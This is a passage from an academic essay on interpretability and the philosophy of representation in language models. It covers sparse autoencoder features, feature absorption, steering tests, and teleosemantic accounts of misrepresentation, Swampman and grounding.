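The method assumes superposition, meaning that a model stores more features than an activation has numbers. Superposition works if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in an activation of two numbers. The features' directions have length one and lie at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative ones to zero recovers the values of all three features exactly. But if all three are active at the same strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

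A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without using labels. It computes a value zᵢ for each feature from the activation h, then rebuilds the activation from those values:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction used to detect feature i, dᵢ is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. The autoencoder is trained to keep ĥ close to h with few values above zero. One autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has about 16,000 features, of which 59 are active on average.

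To label a feature, people or another language model read the texts that activate it most and write a short description. They score the description by how well it predicts whether the feature will be active on other texts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a high score doesn't show that the feature has any causal role, and that labels can score well even on random structure. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

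Steering is a test of use. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature to a chosen value α and keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The result simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting α to zero removes the feature. If the label is right, a large α should make the model write about the labelled concept. A large α may also push the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage".

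### When a feature fires without its concept

Suppose a set of texts contains 100 passages about baseball and 100 about cricket. A feature labelled "baseball" fires on 80 of the baseball passages and 20 of the cricket ones. A researcher could say that the model misrepresented the 20 cricket passages as baseball, widen the label so that those firings count as correct, or say that the autoencoder describes the model's activations badly.

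The usual scores are not enough to determine whether a label is correct. Precision is the share of the feature's firings to which the label applies, recall is the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature fires, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose also that the 20 cricket passages are the only ones that mention an innings.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
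| Baseball | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Baseball or cricket | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Baseball, or cricket with a mention of an innings | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| A list of the passages that activate the feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A label that is too broad lowers the F1 score, but one that matches the feature's activations more closely raises it. The highest-scoring label would therefore list everything that activates the feature, and under that label no activation could count as an error. This is the disjunction problem again, now in the choice of labels. Researchers usually insist on short, natural labels. This is sensible, but it makes the feature's content depend partly on which categories people find natural.

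Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and they explain mismatches between features and tags in two ways. If a feature has high precision and low recall for a tag, or the reverse, they suggest that it probably represents a broader or narrower category, or something close in meaning, which amounts to changing the label. They also suspect that many apparent false firings come from missing tags. For example, a post tagged "PhD" and "Applications" may mention Europe in passing, and a feature for Europe would then fire correctly even though the post has no Europe tag. Both explanations are plausible, and a count of false firings can't show which one applies to a given feature.

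Further experiments could help explain why the feature fired on the 20 cricket passages. If the model misclassified them as baseball, it should make related mistakes, such as giving each team nine players instead of eleven, and turning the feature down should correct those mistakes. If the feature represents bat-and-ball games in general, the model should answer questions about cricket correctly, and the feature should also fire on softball and rounders. If the autoencoder caused the overlap, a probe trained on the same activations may separate the two sports easily, and another autoencoder may have a baseball feature that does not fire on cricket.

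A stray firing is also hard to call an error of the model because the model never computes zᵢ. A frog's visual system produces the signal that its prey-catching machinery uses, but a feature's value is produced by a separate network, the autoencoder. On a producer-based theory like Neander's, whether a firing is an error depends on what training selected the autoencoder to do, which is to rebuild activations from few active features. A stray firing that helps with this isn't a malfunction. A consumer-based theory fits better, because the model's later layers do respond to the direction dᵢ. If turning the feature up makes the model write about baseball and never cricket, we have some reason to count the cricket firings as errors. We would still have to check that the activation contained more of that direction on the cricket passages, and that the autoencoder hadn't just produced a wrong value.

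### When a feature stays silent

The opposite failure is easier to diagnose, at least when the gold label is undisputed. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked it for the first letter of a word. In the fourth layer, feature 6510 of the autoencoder described above seemed to represent "starts with S". This feature can be tested against each of Harding's criteria.

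*Information.* Used as a classifier, feature 6510 had an F1 of 0.81. This is good evidence that the feature carries information, although F1 doesn't measure the amount in bits. F1 also treats false positives and false negatives alike, so a precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.71 gives the same 0.81 as the reverse. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did better than the features of any autoencoder tested.

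To test whether the model uses a feature, Chanin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Feature 6510 is among the features with the largest effects on a sample of words starting with S. It was active on all of them except "short", where its value was already zero, so removing it could change nothing. The feature with by far the largest effect on "short" was 1085, which fires on variants of that one word.

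The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. Later layers were therefore using the information about S carried by a feature whose obvious label is "short".

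*Misrepresentation.* If an inactive feature means "doesn't start with S", feature 6510 misrepresents "short". But the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly, so the activation contains no error to repair. Harding's definition could still wrongly classify this as misrepresentation. Turning on feature 6510 would add more of the S direction and might well raise the score of the letter S, which would count as a correction that improved the output. Requiring the proxies to favour a wrong label before the edit, as the LSTM case suggested, avoids this result.

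Chanin and colleagues call this failure feature absorption and trace it to the pressure to keep few features active. In a small artificial example, one property is present 25 per cent of the time, and a second is present 5 per cent of the time, always together with the first. Giving each property its own feature requires 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features on average. The autoencoder can instead use one feature when the first property occurs alone and another when both occur. This reduces the average to 0.25 and still reconstructs every activation perfectly. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data of this kind, and it learned to do this. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

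Nothing the model does with "short" treats it as an exception, which counts against defending the feature again by relabelling it "starts with S, except 'short'", and the gap comes from the autoencoder. This would be much harder to establish for a feature labelled "deception", since nobody has a complete list of the cases where it should fire. Common practice also makes such gaps easy to miss. According to Chanin and colleagues, most studies look at the texts that activate a feature most, and many of the more rigorous ones measure only precision, which isn't affected by cases where the feature fails to fire.

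Every autoencoder tested showed absorption. Although the model was the same throughout, autoencoders with few active features tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to learn them with low precision and high recall. Whether a feature seems to fire too often or too rarely therefore depends partly on how many active features the researcher chose to allow. This is a good reason to compare several autoencoders before attributing any error to the model.

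Features can also split. One autoencoder had a feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Williams and colleagues argue that researchers see splitting as a problem because they assume a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study both organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and coarser and finer features may likewise suit different purposes. This is a good defence of the two "L" features, since both have clear labels and together they cover the letter. It doesn't apply to feature 6510, because the gaps in that feature serve no purpose for the researcher.

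### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders recover the units a model uses, their features should be good at detecting concepts and at steering the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts taken from existing feature labels. Another language model wrote texts with and without each concept. To make detection harder, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.

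The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score combines these three ratings on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
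| Feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing a different feature for each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the labels caused much of the failure. Wu and colleagues agree, noting that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914, so even the better-chosen features may have detected little beyond vocabulary.

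In the same table, the linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts but the worst of these methods at steering, and the features that were better at detecting concepts were slightly worse at steering. These results show that a label's success at predicting activation is a poor guide to what the feature will do. They don't prove that the model ignores the probe's direction, because damaged fluency can also lower a steering score.

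Comparisons of detection also need tests hard enough to separate the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing, lists nine scores for each dataset. On one dataset the scores barely differ, all lying between 0.965 and 0.999, while on another they range from 0.551 to 0.856.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer a partial reply to Wu and colleagues. They labelled features with Stack Exchange tags, and steering a Gemma 2 model with those features worked almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of further training, though not as well as prompting. Results changed only modestly when they stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, so features chosen mainly for matching a tag also tended to produce that topic. This supports the claim that some features carry usable content. But the procedure kept only the 50 best remaining pairs of feature and tag, whereas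 Wu and colleagues sampled labels at random. Prompts also worked better with the new labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler. The results therefore show that good features exist, but they don't establish how many of the thousands of other features are as good.

### Labels taken from what the model would say

Anthropic's July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* labels a direction by its effect on the model's output, whereas an autoencoder feature is labelled by what activates it. The study calculates how a small change to an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction for each vocabulary item, the one that tends to make the model say that item, now or later. In the terms used for the frog, the study's labels suit a consumer-based theory, while autoencoder labels suit an information-based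 or producer-based one.

To read an activation, the researchers list the words whose directions score highest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was among these words at the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is evidence for the information criterion. To test whether the model uses this information, they swapped the activation's component along the "spider" direction with its component along the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the predicted new answer ranked first after these swaps in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

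These swaps are better evidence about content than making the model say "ant" would be. The "ant" direction was defined by its tendency to produce a word, but swapping it in changed the model's answer about the number of legs, so later layers must have connected it with facts about the animal. The direction might also have contained a trace of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers, which had an effect only at later layers.

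In a related experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. Swapping the directions for two items put the new one among the model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time. The researchers also took a fuller representation of each item from the model's activations and split it into two parts. The part made up of word directions accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rest. A probe could easily draw on the larger part and so detect information that has little effect on the answer.

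An experiment with Spanish passages shows that whether a model uses information it carries depends on the task. When the task was to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap. "Spanish" was among the top words about as often in both tasks, so the model evidently has another way of tracking the language that the swap doesn't affect. If the researchers had tested only continuation, they would have concluded that this state carries information the model doesn't use.

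The swaps, like the false disc in Othello-GPT, show that these states can be wrong, but they don't correct a mistake the model made by itself. We would need a question the model gets wrong while "ant" ranks high in place of "spider", and then a correct answer after replacing "ant" with "spider".

The study also has a version of the labelling problem. Its researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question, and the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps of number words did badly. The model may handle small numbers without using these states, which would mean the states lack a use. Or its states for small numbers may not line up with the directions for the words, in which case the researchers' labels are attached to the wrong directions. The study doesn't rule out either explanation.

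### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature by the evidence each needs. A feature can meet a later level without meeting every earlier one. The last column shows how the levels apply to the experiments above.

| Level | What the claim requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better with the activation than without it | Feature 6510 meets this, with an F1 of 0.81 |
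| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value within a stated error | Linear probes come close, but the studies set no such limit |
| 3. Identification | The method finds the model's own directions | Absorption counts against it |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the rebuilt activation | Untested where researchers add the missing part back |
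| 5. Causal deployment | Editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | The removal of the S direction from feature 1085, and the "spider" swap |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of new changes | The swaps across sixteen kinds of question, which worked in 40 per cent of trials |

A label's score belongs at the first level, even if it is high. Harding's information criterion corresponds roughly to the first two levels and her use criterion to the fifth. None of the levels corresponds to misrepresentation. If a feature fires on baseball and some cricket, and the model treats those passages alike, the labels "baseball" and "baseball, or cricket with a mention of an innings" could lead to the same predictions at all six levels, and differ only on whether the feature is wrong to fire on cricket.

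## What the tests leave open about function, history and the world

Whether a feature's firing on cricket is an error depends on the model's task, which Harding's tests take as given. Most theories of content that explain error don't allow this, because they derive the task from the system's past. Applying them requires knowing how the model came to have its present states, and deciding whether success depends on how the world is or only on what people write about it.

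### Which task sets the standard

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hardly spreads, and nobody retrains the model, so it still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

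Harding's test of misrepresentation gives opposite results for the two tasks. In an invented example, 95 per cent of new texts have "Warsaw" and 5 per cent have "Kraków". The model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.01. A correcting intervention, with "Kraków" as the gold label, changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8.

| Task | Average loss before (bits) | Average loss after (bits) | Did the activation misrepresent the capital? |
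|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | 0.48 | 3.17 | no |
| Name the actual capital | 6.64 | 0.32 | yes |

The weights, the gold label and the edit are the same in both rows.

Shea would choose between the tasks by asking which outcomes stabilised the model's behaviour. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the only feedback is the difference between the predicted word and the actual one, which does not depend on whether the text is true. Williams therefore takes the task of a purely pre-trained model to be predicting text.

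He thinks the task changes when developers fine-tune the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. If the raters prefer accurate answers, training favours some answers because they are accurate, and giving accurate answers becomes part of the model's task.

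Millikan would look at the later layers, which consume the state, and ask what had to be true in the past for their responses to do what training preserved those layers for. In pre-training, the responses succeeded when "Warsaw" was the next word, so the most direct candidate for the state's content is a fact about the text. The fact that Warsaw was the capital of Poland helps explain why the word was there, but it explains the success less directly. After fine-tuning for accuracy, the fact about Poland is a stronger candidate.

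In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also give fine-tuning this role. They report an objection from the philosopher Grindrod, who finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, when pre-training is what makes the models impressive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how impressive its outputs are, since many simple animals have states with content. This answers the charge of oddness but leaves open which of the model's many states gained a new function through fine-tuning.

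A prompt can set yet another task, and a new task can change what is relevant. *Use and usability* gives the example of a rat in a maze, for which the texture of the walls is irrelevant until it looks for a place to climb out. Harding doubts whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as a stabilising process. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful. They argue that if a prompt pairs colour words with points in a colour space, the model's success in predicting the next word depends on the colours themselves. But such examples give the model no feedback on anything it has done, and its weights don't change. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is a better candidate for a stabilising process.

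Harding also points out that selection works on populations of models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use. By that standard, a chatbot's task might include pleasing its customers, and it can do that through either flattery or accuracy.

### A duplicate without a past

Probes and edits use only a network's weights and some inputs, so they would give the same results on any network with the same weights, whatever its history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This Swampman behaves as the original would, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Classical teleosemantics bases content on functions and functions on history, so it implies that his states have no content. Critics find this hard to accept, because his states are organised exactly like ours.

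Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would pass all of Harding's tests. But they deny that its states represent anything, because without a history there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply that history. Landau and Keren explain that Shea takes a similar view of Swampman, whose states acquire content once he starts to learn from feedback.

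Another reply drops the requirement of an actual history. In an online debate, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant argues that the duplicate's thoughts are meaningful because they are still best explained as optimised to match the world, much as a grandmaster's moves are explained by the desire to win. Another objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, since the past no longer helps determine content. The objection seems right, though it may not matter to someone who mainly wants to predict what the duplicate will do.

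Nobody will ever encounter a Swamp LLM, a model whose weights arose by chance rather than through training. An ordinary copy of a trained model doesn't count, because its weights result from the original's training. In practice, a network that passes Harding's tests almost certainly has a history of training, but the tests don't show what that history was.

That gap matters in a second case from Coelho Mollo and Millière, in which a model with only pre-training happens to have the same weights as a model that also had preference tuning. They conclude that some states would have content in the preference-tuned model but not in the other. Two models are extremely unlikely to match in all their weights by coincidence, but a single state could easily be the same in a pre-trained model and in the chatbot that developers make from it. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the state for Poland's capital unchanged.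 If fine-tuning would have changed the state had it led to false answers, we can say that the state survived because it was accurate. Otherwise, its accuracy doesn't explain why it survived, and we can't determine which is the case from the final weights alone.

### Testing why a state was kept

Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference shouldn't matter to anyone who already accepts that learning can give rise to functions. A more serious difficulty is that training can leave a network with information that serves no purpose, as with the image network that carried information about pose that its task didn't require.

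One way to test whether training strengthened an encoding because of the information it carried is to compare checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. At each checkpoint, an experimenter could measure how well a probe finds a property and how much the loss rises when an edit removes it. If the encoding grows stronger while the model depends on it, this supports the claim. Sutter and colleagues did something close to this with the Pythia models and found that the match to the "who was named first" variable improved roughly in step with accuracy, though both improvements could have depended on some third change.

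Checkpoints can also help test when content begins. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only where something downstream already uses that state in an organised way. A network with random weights has no such organisation, yet it carries a lot of information. A linear probe could read parts of speech from an untrained network almost as well as from ELMo. If a property were readable from the first training step but useful only from step 3,000, a teleosemantic theory should date its content no earlier than then.

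Altering the training data would be a stronger test. Researchers could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, one on ordinary English and the other on English in which every verb has a single form for singular and plural, as "walked" already does. If the subject's number is equally easy to find in both copies, agreement can't be the main reason the model encodes it, though pronouns such as "it" and "they" might be. If the encoding is much weaker in the second copy, agreement probably helped to produce it.

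To learn what keeps the encoding in place, we could instead continue training the first copy on the altered text. If the encoding fades, but not during the same amount of further training on ordinary English, its usefulness for agreement was probably maintaining it. If it remains, we learn little, because training may leave an encoding in place even when it no longer helps with agreement.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on random legal games, and their probes decoded the board state more accurately from the second. But the board state helps predict moves in both kinds of game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its usefulness for prediction.

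### Text or world

A model that has received only text can plausibly represent grammatical number, because grammatical number is a property of text. It is less obvious whether such a model can represent Poland. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where symbols lead only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for language models the vector grounding problem. A language model turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, and the question is whether any of these lists is about something beyond language, regardless of how human readers interpret it.

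Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus may send "coconut" at the right moments, but intuitively the signal isn't about coconuts, because the octopus has no way of connecting the signal to them.

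Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection for doing so. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning for accuracy. They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in limited domains, such as Othello. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences.

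On this account, a camera or a robot body isn't enough to change what a language model represents. SayCan (2022) uses a language model to break a request, such as cleaning up a spilled drink, into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the body adds anything to what the model represents. In RT-2, by contrast, training adjusts the model itself to produce actions that achieve goals in the physical world, which could give its states new functions.

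*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) applies the same kind of theory and reaches a different conclusion. It holds that states in pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The second claim is a good objection to the argument from fine-tuning, because if every rater believes a false answer, the procedure rewards it. A defender can reply that raters' beliefs are often true because of how the world is, and that this helps explain why training on them produces a useful model. The objection is also weaker where training rewards a program for passing its tests, because the reward then depends on the test result rather than on a rater's belief.

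Cojocariu (2026) rejects the shared starting point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holding that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that simple minds do this without representing anything. If so, no training record could show that a language model's states are grounded. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states have conditions under which they are correct, and they deny that this amounts to understanding. Refuting them would require showing that nothing can be correct or incorrect for a system to which nothing matters.

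Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the structure of the world or the structure of text. He starts from work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that adding one particular vector changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and that adding the same vector elsewhere could turn "China" into "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the other cases suggest that the model uses a regular relation between its states for countries and its states for capitals. That relation might mirror the one between the places themselves, or only a pattern in how people use the places' names.

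For some countries, the city mentioned most often with the country is not its capital. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Williams suggests adjusting a layer's activations to fit either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. For a pre-trained model, performance means giving high probability to what people write. Even by that measure, fitting the true capitals could help more, because a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the right answer and move away from it.

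For a model fine-tuned for accuracy, performance means giving true answers, so the experiment has the same weakness as the repairs of agreement errors. Moving the activation for Australia towards Canberra may just supply the word that counts as correct. A better test would measure something else that depends on the capital, such as which city the model names when asked where foreign embassies are.

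In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues moved the activations for cities along directions that tracked latitude and longitude. Moving them away from a city's true position made two pre-trained models much worse at naming its country, and moving them towards it helped slightly. Williams objects that the experimenters scored the answers by truth, although the models' task was to predict text, and that they didn't compare the models' map of cities with any structure in the text. The scoring may make little difference, since people usually write the right country. The missing comparison is a more serious problem, because nearby towns also tend to appear in the same texts.

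### Properties that training never separates

Suppose an experimenter trains a small model on invented descriptions of countries. Each description gives the populations of two cities, identifies the one with the parliament, and ends by naming the capital. In every training text, the larger city has the parliament and is the capital. Before naming the capital, the model enters a state that marks one of the cities. The state could mean "the larger city" or "the city with the parliament", and the training texts fit both meanings. The experimenter then writes new texts in which the smaller city has the parliament, and finds that the state still marks the larger one.

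| Text | Larger city | Parliament | City marked | If it means "larger" | If it means "has the parliament" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | A | A | correct | correct |
| New | A | B | A | correct | wrong |

If swapping the mark also changes the answer, the experiment has established that, on these texts, the model's earlier layers respond to population and its later layers output the name of whichever city the state marks. On a theory like Neander's, this is good evidence that the state means "the larger city".

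It doesn't settle whether the model has made a mistake on the new texts. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what had to be true when the later layers succeeded in the past, and both conditions were true every time. Either regularity explains equally well why the model's past answers were right, even if we might prefer "has the parliament" because it is closer to what makes a city a capital. Training on the new texts wouldn't reveal the earlier content either, because it would reward one reading over the other for the first time and so give the state a new function.

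Separating facts about the world from facts about text is harder still, because every input to the model is a text. Suppose most texts give the wrong distance between two towns, but the travel times scattered through other texts fit only the right one. If a state matches the true distance, and the model uses it to predict new travel times, then the state isn't just recording the distance most texts give. A sceptic could reply that it represents the distance the texts jointly imply. To distinguish that from the true distance, we would need texts that are misleading as a whole, and the state would presumably match the texts. But a person with the same misleading evidence would also get the distance wrong, and we would still take their belief to be about the towns.

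Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This is a reasonable answer where two contents explain the same successes and failures. It works less well for the two cities, where the choice between candidate contents changes which new answers count as errors.

In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because its training rewarded distinctions that people don't draw. The state in the example might track a mixture of population and other cues that we have no word for. A test that separates "larger" from "has the parliament" would then make the state look like an unreliable detector of one or the other.
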